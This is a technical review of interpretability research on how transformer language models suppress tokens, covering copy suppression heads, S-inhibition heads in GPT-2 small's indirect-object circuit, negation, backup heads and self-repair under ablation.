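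The paper also measures calibration, meaning how well the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Most heads make GPT-2 small more overconfident, but 10.7 makes it less so. Removing the head's direct effect changes the calibration score by more than the model's original overconfidence. The paper describes this as a change from overconfident to underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the head reduces overconfidence, because removing such a head should make the model more overconfident. The claim itself fits the rest of the evidence.

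A good effect on calibration doesn't show that the head formed for that reason. McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **Overconfidence.** Once a token is almost certain, raising its logit further gains almost nothing if it is right and costs a lot if it is wrong. Training may therefore reward a head that holds such predictions back.
- **Naive copying.** Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. Early heads may learn to repeat them indiscriminately, and later heads may learn to correct this.
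- **Shared matrices.** If a model uses one matrix for both embeddings and output, the embedding of the current token directly raises that token's own logit. A negative head could cancel this.

The third explanation can't be complete, because McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) reported weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which have separate matrices, in the first version of their paper. But the strongest negative heads they found were all in models with a shared matrix, so sharing may still contribute.

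Checkpoints saved during training offer some evidence on the second. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a period early in training when models rank the repeated name above the correct one more often than chance. When accuracy is lowest, components are already writing the repeated name, and suppression develops later. In each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the study picked the head that lowered the repeated name most at the end of training and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. Unlike 10.7 in IOI, these heads help with the task, because the name they lower is wrong. The order of events is what we would expect if suppression develops to correct naive copying, but it doesn't rule out the overconfidence explanation, since indiscriminate copying is also a likely source of overconfidence.

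### The same heads on other tasks and in other models

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text reaches "A" again, the head raises the logit of "B". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that some heads, called anti-induction heads, lower the logit of "B" instead. McDougall and colleagues suspected that these were copy suppression heads responding to the induction heads' prediction.

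Heads from several model families were scored on two tasks, indirect object identification (IOI) and repeated sequences of random tokens. Among the heads with positive scores on both, the two scores correlated strongly, and head 10.7 ranked first on each task. Random tokens have no grammar or indirect objects, so the head's behaviour in IOI can't depend on either. A researcher who studied only one of the tasks might have concluded that the head was specialized for it.

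Copy suppression is harder to see in larger models. In GPT-2 medium, two heads stood out on the attention-side test, and both were among the three most negative heads on IOI. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression heads in models as large as Pythia-6B, and in Llama-2 7B and 13B. Each head's direct effect was much smaller in the Llama models, which they take as a sign that larger models spread the work over more heads. The Llama models also showed no division into positive and negative heads on IOI. The detailed evidence from the weights comes from GPT-2, and McDougall and colleagues say they have no mechanistic understanding of the larger cases.

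### Forbidding a word in Llama-2

A prompt can also ask for suppression. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), who are not the IOI team, told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete a fact truthfully without using a certain word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", they forbade either the correct answer, "California", or a harmless word such as "Florida". Forbidding the correct answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average is that large partly because the team kept only prompts on which the odds fell at least a hundredfold.

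They then split the residual stream at the last position into 1,057 writes, one each from the embedding, 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers. In a run that forbade a harmless word, they replaced individual writes with those from the run that forbade the right answer, and recomputed only the output. Replacing 35 writes, from 28 heads and 7 MLP layers, suppressed the answer as strongly as replacing all 1,057. The same test took 36 replacements in the 13B model and 34 in the 70B model.

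The ten most important heads resemble 10.7. On average, they give the forbidden word 19.64% of their attention, compared with 0.86% for the other heads. A suppression score computed from the weights is negative if a head lowers the token it attends to more than it lowers other tokens. This score averages −1.22 for the top ten heads and +0.12 for the rest. The top heads also attend to the forbidden word more when it is the right answer than when it isn't, as expected if they perform copy suppression.

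The resemblance weakens further down the ranking:

| Head | Rank of 1,057 | Attention to the forbidden word | Suppression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9 | 1 | 57.1% | −2.5 |
| 31.27 | 12 | 0.04% | −0.4 |
| 19.13 | 71 | 8.4% | −0.6 |
| 29.19 | 1,050 | 3.2% | +1.5 |

The 35 include head 31.27, which hardly attends to the forbidden word, but not head 19.13, which scores higher on both measures. The team couldn't fully work out the attention mechanism of even one suppressing head, and concluded that the model relies on varied, messy heuristics.

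An adversarial change to the prompt supports that conclusion. When the forbidden word is "floor", the model answers "California" with a probability of 96.3%. Changing "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California" lowers this to 17.7%, because the suppressing heads now attend to "California" even though it isn't the forbidden word. Restoring the top head's output from the original run raises the probability to 37.3%, and restoring the outputs of the top three heads and the top four MLP layers raises it to 94.3%.

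The patching method measures how much a component's write changes between the two runs, so it can't distinguish a component that starts pushing "California" down from one that was pushing it up and stops. The second change would be a sign of upstream gating. Attention and suppression scores make subtraction the better explanation for the top ten heads as a group, but a head like 31.27, which barely attends to the forbidden word, could be a promoter that something else has switched off, and the published figures aren't enough to tell.

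Attention alone also doesn't show whether a head is suppressing a word. A head that attends to a word may copy it or subtract it, and the two can be distinguished only by what the head writes to the residual stream. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examines prompts that call for suppressing a concept. Average attention to the concept's words is slightly lower on these prompts than on prompts that mention the concept directly, but some middle-layer heads attend to those words more.

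### Processing "not": subtraction or construction

Subtraction seems well suited to negation. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could promote animals in general and then subtract the amphibians. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this suppression hypothesis with a construction hypothesis, in which the model first builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that then promotes suitable answers such as "dog".

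The test uses 162 questions in four phrasings each, and pairs every negated prompt with a positive version that has "indeed" in place of "not". The six models tested, all with around 7 billion parameters, preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding "not" still moved the logits in the right direction at least 95% of the time, so some part of each model processes the negation.

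Attention in the later layers causes some of the errors on negated prompts, because it promotes answers like "frog" that are associated with "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues ablated this attention by letting heads attend only to the current token and the first token of the prompt. This raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B.

Zhou and colleagues used these two models to find the mechanism that does handle "not". Early attention layers carry information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase, where a simple classifier can detect it almost perfectly by layer 4. In Llama, the attention layers around layer 14 then pass the result to the last position, and ablating them there sharply reduces accuracy. The researchers multiplied the outputs of layers 10 to 18 by the output matrix and had another language model judge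 the ten tokens that each layer raised most. In more than 80% of the examples, at least one layer promoted something related to "not Y", such as "solid" for "not gas". Among the tokens that each layer lowered most, they used the same method and found words related to Y, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", in more than 30% of the examples. Both counts peaked at layer 14. They concluded that the models both construct the meaning of "not Y" and suppress Y, and that construction plays the larger part.

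Evidence from later MLP layers was consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues split the MLP outputs into features and inspected those that contributed most to the right answer. The tokens these features raised were related to the concept, while the tokens they lowered were mostly uninterpretable. The sample was small, with 13 interpretable features from 8 of about 20 prompts.

The comparison between 80% and 30% is probably less exact than it looks. Both figures are shares of examples in which the judge found a related word, and they don't measure how far the logits moved. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", which makes evidence for construction easier to find. Both figures also depend on the output matrix, so they cover only tokens that attention raises or lowers directly. If a head in layer 14 kept a later neuron from promoting "frog" without lowering "frog" directly, the 30%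 would not include that suppression.

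## Heads that redirect other heads' attention: S-inhibition in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small also suppresses names by gating. Its name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so on the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they could copy "John" as easily as "Mary". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 prevent this by changing the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend mostly to "Mary". Wang and colleagues call these four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the second clause, "John".

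### From the repeated name to the output

On this prompt, the circuit works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal about where it is. Induction heads contribute to the same signal by a different route. Earlier heads have copied information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went".
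2. At the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 put about half of their attention (0.51 on average) on the second "John" and copy the signal to the last position.
3. Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 compute their queries from the stream at the last position, which now contains the signal. They attend to "Mary" more than to either "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads, or 28 according to the conference abstract by Wang and colleagues. It also includes negative name mover heads, which subtract from the output, and backup name movers, which matter mainly when someone removes the regular name movers.

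The layers are in the order that gating requires, since the S-inhibition heads come before all three name movers.

### Lowering one score in a softmax

If an S-inhibition head adds a vector s to the stream at the last position, a name mover's attention score for position j changes by

(s W_Q) · k_j

where W_Q is the name mover's query matrix and k_j is the key at position j. (This leaves out normalisation and a constant scaling factor.) The same s affects every position's score, so it can lower "John" and spare "Mary" only by using something that differs between their keys.

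Suppose both names start with a score of 2 and s lowers the score of "John" to 0. Suppose also that the name mover adds 5 times its attention weight on a name to that name's logit.

| | "Mary", no inhibition | "John", no inhibition | "Mary", with inhibition | "John", with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Added to the logit | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

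The logit difference rises from 0 to 3.8. Direct logit attribution assigns the whole increase to the name mover, because the S-inhibition head writes nothing along either name's output column.

The name mover still writes 5 units in total, and only the split between the names has changed. This differs from the pure gating in network B, where the target's activation dropped to zero. The S-inhibition head is a suppressor for the direction of "John" because its write reduces what the name mover contributes there, though the same write boosts the contribution in the direction of "Mary".

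A head that only subtracted 3.8 from the logit of "John" would produce the same logit difference. We can distinguish this from redirection by comparing each name with a third name that isn't in the prompt. Relative to the third name, redirection raises "Mary" by 1.9 and lowers "John" by 1.9, while subtraction lowers "John" by 3.8 and leaves "Mary" unchanged.

How far a head is redirected depends on what else it could attend to. Many heads put weight on the first token of the prompt when they have nothing useful to read. If that token scores 4 in the example, the two names start with weights of 0.11 each. Lowering the score of "John" to 0 cuts its weight to 0.02, but "Mary" only rises to 0.12, because most of the freed weight goes to the first token. The head nearly stops copying "John" but copies little more of "Mary", so it is closer to being switched off than redirected. In the real model,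 the name movers give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average, so redirection is the better description.

### Tracing back from the name movers

In their first search, Wang and colleagues patched only the direct path from each head to the logits, so they found the name movers and head 10.7 but not the S-inhibition heads.

They then asked whether other heads influence the name movers' values, keys or queries. The values seemed to do little more than copy the input token, and the key for "Mary" is computed early in the sentence, before either name repeats, so it can't depend on which one does. That left the queries at the last position as the likely route of influence.

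Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the path patching, replacing each head's output only along its paths to the name movers' queries and recomputing everything downstream of those queries. Patching head 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10 lowered the logit difference significantly. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

This second search was possible only because the first had found the name movers. The first search would have missed them if the S-inhibition heads switched them off completely, as the suppressor does in network B.

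After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues found S-inhibition heads among the heads that directly raised the logit difference. In the intact model, though, S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing the name movers' queries.

### The token signal and the position signal

The keys of "Mary" and "John" differ because they come from different words at different positions, and the S-inhibition heads use both differences. Their token signal reduces the name movers' attention to the word "John", and their position signal reduces attention to the position where "John" first occurred, whatever word is there.

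To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into the run on the original sentence:

- "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" keeps the position signal but carries an unrelated name.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the token signal but reverses the position signal, because "John" now comes first.
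- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" reverses both.

Combining these changes gives six conditions. The table shows the average logit difference in each.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals conflict in the top right and bottom left cells. In both, the model prefers the name that the position signal favours, so position matters more. Wang and colleagues fit all six values with a simple sum:

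logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. The variable t is defined the same way for the token signal and is 0 for an unrelated name. The average error is 7% of the unmodified logit difference.

Reversing both signals makes the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it almost as strongly as they normally copy "Mary". This is the best evidence that the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers. If the S-inhibition heads only turned the name movers on or off, reversing their signals could remove the preference for "Mary", but we wouldn't expect it to create a preference for "John" that is almost as strong.

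The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads with outputs from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences that repeated a different name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John", because the logit difference was almost unchanged (3.57 compared with 3.56) when the outputs came from sentences with a longer opening, which moves both mentions by the same amount. Wang and colleagues say they don't have a complete account of what either signal contains.

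### One direction that selects a position

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these signals in the weights. They began with a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed for how strongly one matrix writes into the directions that another reads:

composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

The bars stand for a matrix's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). W₁ is the S-inhibition head's combined value and output matrix, and W₂ is the name mover's combined query and key matrix. The score was too noisy to help when used on whole heads, and pairs known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

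The score became useful after a singular value decomposition split each head's value and output matrix into a sum of 64 parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. One part of head 8.6, when paired with name mover 9.9, scored five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6. The other S-inhibition heads also had one or two dominant parts.

To test whether these parts matter, Merullo and colleagues deleted them from the weights one at a time and measured head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting a single part generally lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, though deleting one from head 7.3 had little effect on its own. These reductions are modest, but each deletion removes only one of 64 parts from one of four heads.

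They also replaced a head's whole output with a chosen multiple of the direction that its dominant part writes. For head 8.10, moving one way along this direction shifted head 9.9's attention away from the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way shifted it away from the second, regardless of which name was repeated. Because the inserted vector came from the weights, it contained no information about the names in the prompt.

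The output matrix reveals which word head 10.7 suppresses, but it is a poor tool for finding a head like 8.10, because the direction that 8.10 writes has no fixed link to a word. The same vector can suppress "John" in one sentence and "Mary" in another, depending on the order of the names.

The mechanism extends beyond pairs of names. Merullo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on recalling an item from a list and found a three-dimensional space that indexes the items by position. Recall gets worse as the list grows. They attribute this partly to too many items sharing the space. They often raised accuracy by more than 20% by intervening on the mechanism.

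### The same heads in the Colored Objects task

In an earlier study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, the same team tried to improve a model's performance on a new task, Colored Objects, by making its S-inhibition heads work on it. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then ask for the pencil's colour. The team used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small does poorly on this task. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

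On IOI, GPT-2 medium has inhibition heads that work like those in GPT-2 small. It also has a negative mover head, 19.1, which attends to the second mention of the repeated name and subtracts that name from the output. In this model, the subtraction helps with the task, and 19.1 has the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head.

Neither mechanism works properly on Colored Objects. The inhibition heads are active, but they attend to all the colours, including the right one, and patching them improves the logit difference slightly. Head 19.1 puts most of its attention on the first token and usually less than 5% on the colours. Other heads, which the study calls content gatherers, pass the mover heads information about which object the question asks about. The team suggests that this information may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use.

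They therefore forced three inhibition heads and 19.1 to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes. Both forms of suppression work here, and either alone gives most of the improvement.

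The 93.7% result shows that the rest of the circuit responds correctly once the inhibition heads have the right information. It doesn't measure what the model could do unaided, because the researchers supplied those heads with information about which answers were wrong. Changes in the mover heads' attention support this interpretation. After the intervention, the mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. If these are shares of total attention, most of the freed attention went to other tokens, so the intervention partly redirected the mover heads and partly suppressed them.

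### Prompts in which both names repeat

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit's algorithm as finding all the names, removing any that occur twice and outputting the one that remains. This algorithm gives no answer if both names occur twice, so such prompts are a natural test of whether the circuit follows it.

For this test, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where "John" gives the drink. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. The longer text wasn't the cause, because the error rate was only 0.4% when the added sentence was about "John". When it was about "Mary", the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John".

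In August 2026, a forum post challenged the account with a subtler repetition, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The comparison prompts gave the park a neutral name, such as "Cedar Park". Over 128 pairs of prompts, repeating "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 and accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate token heads did respond to the extra "Mary", directing more than half of their attention from it to the first one. The post presents this as evidence that detecting a duplicate isn't enough to suppress it.

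The two results are compatible if the S-inhibition heads suppress the name they attend to, whether or not other names repeat. In the park prompts, they mostly kept attending to the second "John", so they did little to reduce the name movers' attention to "Mary". The three-step summary is therefore too simple, but the S-inhibition heads still have the same role. It is still unclear what determines where these heads attend. Wang and colleagues list this among the things they don't understand, and the forum test can't be used to find out because it recorded attention and outputs but included no patching.

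### Detecting a repeated name before suppressing it

Studies of training also distinguish detecting a duplicated name from suppressing it. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026) observed the early dip in IOI accuracy below chance in 15 training runs. During this dip in Pythia-160M, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations) identified a duplicated name at its second mention with 99% accuracy, while the model chose the right name only 41% of the time. However, the probe already reached about 89% at random initialisation, so most of its accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

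In a patching experiment, the study replaced the activation at the second mention with one from a prompt in which the name doesn't repeat. This raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after recovery. So the information at that position first makes the model favour the wrong name and later helps it choose the right one.

*Copying Before Suppression* found nearly the same changes (+0.92 and −4.13) with random vectors of the same length as the original activations. The effect therefore comes from removing the original activations at the second mention, and the name in the replacement prompt hardly matters. The logit difference improved in all four models tested when averages from prompts without a repeated name replaced the outputs of the heads that copy the repeated name at the low point.

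The suppressor that later develops in Pythia-160M is head 8.9. At the low point, it puts less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of the name. This rises to 85% a thousand training steps later and 93% by the end of training. When the researchers copied only the head's final weights into the early model, the logit difference moved 35% of the way to its final value. Equivalent transplants moved it 68% of the way in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model.

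But head 8.9 in Pythia-160M mainly illustrates subtraction. At the end of training, its output has a direct projection of −6.22 on the repeated name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work that classes it as a copy suppression head. The paper also lists heads 6.6, 7.2 and 7.9 as S-inhibition heads, so the model seems to use both forms of suppression on this task.

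That makes another result from *Detection Without Suppression* harder to interpret. The paper reports that S-inhibition heads have little measurable effect during the dip and eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers. If these heads include head 8.9, the 10.8 figure mixes gating with subtraction. The evidence that suppression develops after copying is therefore stronger for subtraction than for gating.

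### How the two forms get confused

The name "S-inhibition" could mean that the heads inhibit attention to the subject or that they inhibit the subject's logit, and either would make "John" less likely. Haklay and colleagues reproduce an example of the resulting confusion. They had built an AI agent that works out the roles of heads in known circuits, and wanted to know whether its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, might simply remember published results. They asked Claude and GPT-5, which graded the agent's answers, to describe the IOI circuit from memory.

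Claude listed the four correct heads and described them as suppressing attention to the subject. GPT-5 wrote that the S-inhibition heads identify the subject and "actively suppress its logit at the final position". It described a vector that points against the subject's output column, which would be a direct negative write, and mentioned an influence on the name movers only as an additional effect. It also wrongly listed 7.6 as one of the heads and said that head 10.7 lowers the subject's logit, when on this task 10.7 mainly attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit.

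Wang and colleagues' first search contradicts a prediction of GPT-5's version. If the S-inhibition heads mainly worked by directly lowering the logit for "John", patching their direct paths to the logits would have lowered the logit difference substantially, and the search would have found them along with the name movers.

The agent would find it hard to settle the question by experiment. It can inspect attention patterns, multiply a head's write by the output matrix and run activation patching, but it has no tool for path patching. It could show that head 7.9 attends to the second "John", does little to lower that name's logit directly and still affects the answer, but not that the effect runs through the name movers' queries. Its instructions also tell it to conclude that a head was suppressing a token if patching the head raises that token's probability, which happens with both forms of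 suppression.

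## Backup heads that stay quiet until other heads are removed

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference on the IOI task fell by only 5%, even though these heads write most of the answer. They repeated the path patching they had used to find the name movers, and this time found other heads writing "Mary" to the output. They named eight of these the backup name mover heads.

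This kind of compensation, in which later components change their output to make up for an ablated one, is called self-repair. Here, the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, subtract less from "Mary", and the backup heads copy more of it. The same ablation therefore weakens suppression by subtraction and appears to lift the suppression that keeps the backup heads inactive.

### What the eight heads did before the ablation

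Wang and colleagues chose the eight by their direct effect after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown. They kept the heads that changed the logit difference by more than 2% and didn't belong to another group, and they describe the choice as arbitrary. In the intact model, the eight behave in several different ways:

| Heads | Behaviour in the intact model |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend to and copy names much as the name movers do |
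| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and seems to copy it |

Half of the backup heads were thus already doing what the name movers do, on a smaller scale. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 were active too, but they raised both names almost equally, so they hardly affected the logit difference. Gong and colleagues found that the eight heads' combined direct contribution to the logit difference rose from +0.57 in the intact model to +1.68 after the name movers were removed, while the logit difference itself fell from 2.57 to 2.29.

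Layer order also limits which backup heads the name movers could be gating. The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, so backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 read the residual stream before any name mover has written to it, and ablating the name movers can't change their output. Their measured effect can still change a little through normalisation or later MLP layers, which path patching counts as part of the direct route. The four backup heads in layer 10 can respond to 9.6 and 9.9, and the two in layer 11 can respond to all three name movers. The name movers can therefore gate at most six of the eight backup heads.

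### Opposite reactions to a predicted name

McDougall and colleagues compared how the negative heads and the backup heads respond when the name movers predict a name:

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to "Mary" when the name movers predict it | Higher | Lower |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
| Response to ablating the name movers | Attend to it less and subtract less | Attend to it more and copy more |
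| Form of suppression that the ablation relieves | Direct negative write | Upstream gating |

The name movers are the target of suppression in one column and the suppressor in the other. The negative heads subtract from what the name movers contribute, while the name movers' output turns the backup heads' attention away from "Mary".

The evidence for the first row comes from the weights. McDougall and colleagues took the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. For each name, they computed what a name mover would write if it copied that name, and used the result as the query input of a later head. Then, for each name, such as "Mary", they ranked the 141 copied names by how strongly each made the later head attend to "Mary". Copying "Mary" itself ranks first if it produces the most attention to "Mary", and last if it produces the least. They took the median of these ranks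 over all the names for each pair of heads. They found that negative heads attend more to a name that a name mover has copied, while backup heads attend less to it.

This calculation uses no prompts and no ablation, so the link exists in the intact model. However, it leaves out everything else that feeds into a real query.

To find out how much of the self-repair each group provides, McDougall and colleagues measured every downstream component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). The share of component c is

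(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all downstream components. This is the source of the 39% for the two negative heads. The formula treats the two forms of suppression alike. A negative head that goes from −2 to −0.5 and a backup head that goes from 0.5 to 2 each add 1.5, and only the sign of x shows which of them was subtracting. The remaining 61% isn't all due to the backup heads either, since it is the net change in everything else downstream, including any heads whose contribution fell.

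Even the negative heads do slightly more than stop subtracting. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 had a positive effect on the logit difference after the ablation. If the head had only stopped subtracting, its effect would have been zero. This may be because the head then subtracts more from "John" than from "Mary", but they didn't test this.

### The signal that keeps the backup heads quiet

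McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backup heads respond to the prediction of "Mary" itself, as the negative heads partly do. They edited the queries of the later heads, removing only the part of the earlier heads' output that lies along the output column for "Mary" and holding the normalisation factor fixed. This hardly changed most backup heads' contribution to the logit difference, so the signal that keeps them quiet must lie mostly in the rest of the name movers' output.

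The experiment that added extra copies of head 9.9's output to the queries supports the same conclusion. The part of that output along the column for "Mary" was enough to make the negative heads attend more to "Mary". The full output makes backup heads attend less to "Mary", but the part along the column didn't reliably do this.

So we can't determine from the output matrix what signal the backup heads read. Nobody has identified this signal, but it could mean something like "a name has already been copied".

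In another model, the signal may not come directly from the ablated heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more and copy suppression fell almost to zero. A second experiment kept the retrieval heads and removed their contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy suppression heads' contribution still rose, as expected if they were subtracting less, but the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. If the retrieval heads gate the backup heads in this model, they probably do so through intermediate components.

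### The Hydra effect in a model with 7 billion parameters

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer, one at a time, by replacing the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect on the model's top prediction before and after.

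If nothing compensated, ablating a layer would lower the predicted token's logit by at least the layer's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found that for most layers the drop was smaller. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then raised the token's logit more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. The other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLP layers had been lowering the token's logit, which they called erasure, and these layers now lowered it less.

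Across all the prompts, the size of the lost direct effect best predicted the downstream response for ablations at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. In the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers did more of the compensating after ablations in early layers, while at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers that erased less.

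The MLP result is good evidence for subtraction, because the negative contributions are visible in the intact model and shrink when the team removes what those contributions were cancelling. The attention result is harder to classify because the study didn't examine individual heads. A layer's contribution is the sum over its heads, so layer 20 could contribute more because a quiet head has started to copy or because a negative head has stopped subtracting.

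### Ablating one head at a time

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) asked whether ablating a single head, which is less drastic than ablating a whole layer, would give cleaner results. They ran several model families on ordinary text, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect on it. If a head was adding 0.5 to the logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

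Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the compensation was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it more than made up for the removed head, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda traced some of the compensation to erasure neurons, individual MLP neurons that subtract part of what a head adds, much as head 10.7 does with the name movers. When the head is ablated, the subtraction also shrinks or disappears, an effect they call anti-erasure.

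Researchers ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M and selected the tokens where the last MLP layer compensated most. For each token, they examined the neuron that compensated most and found that it had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden the neuron's subtraction.

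A few neurons can have a large effect. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, on over 40% of the tokens where head 30.8 mattered most, the most active repairing neuron made up for 10% of the head's direct effect. But which neurons do the repairing varies with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change by small amounts that largely cancel, and that the strongest neurons therefore don't account for all of the repair.

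**Normalisation.** Some self-repair needs no component to react at all. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the last normalisation then scales up everything that is left. If r is the old scaling factor divided by the new one, the change in the correct token's logit is

(r − 1) × (original logit) + r × (change in the head's direct effect)

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and ablating it makes r equal to 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though the outputs of all other components are unchanged.

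When the output of head 11.2 in Pythia-160M was replaced with the head's output on other text, r was above 1 on about 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. The figure was 99% for mean ablation and 100% for zero ablation, another reason to be careful with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% and treat the figure as a rough indication. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. Normalisation seems to matter less for the backup heads in the IOI task. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, removing the name movers still increased the effect of ablating the backup heads by about 80% as much as it did without fixing them.

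### Suppressed or merely redundant?

A backup head might matter only after an ablation because something was suppressing it, or because it was redundant. A redundant head writes the same vector whether or not the name movers work. Since logits are sums, its direct contribution should stay the same when someone removes the name movers, apart from normalisation, while a suppressed head's contribution should rise.

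As a group, the backup heads fit the second prediction, because their contribution roughly tripled. Gong and colleagues also showed that this rise affects the logit difference, which fell by a further 0.57 when they removed the name movers but held the backup heads' outputs at their original values. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations. This ratio should be near 1 for parts that write independently.

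It could still be that the ablation provokes the activity instead of releasing it. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablated model can be in a state that no real text would produce, and that its behaviour there may say little about normal operation. Several results make this unlikely to be the full explanation for GPT-2 small:

- **The reaction is specific.** Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for the damage they did and for their depth. They ranked heads by how much their importance grew after each removal, and scored how well the ranking picked out the eight backup heads, with 0.5 meaning chance. Removing the name movers gave about 0.94, and the other sets gave 0.40 on average.
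- **Backup heads copy names in intact models.** Rushing and Nanda saw them do this on general text.
- **The backup heads can use the name movers' input.** When Rushing and Nanda gave them the stream that the name movers read, they began to copy names. This removes everything written in between, so it shows that something there was stopping them, but not that it was the name movers' output.

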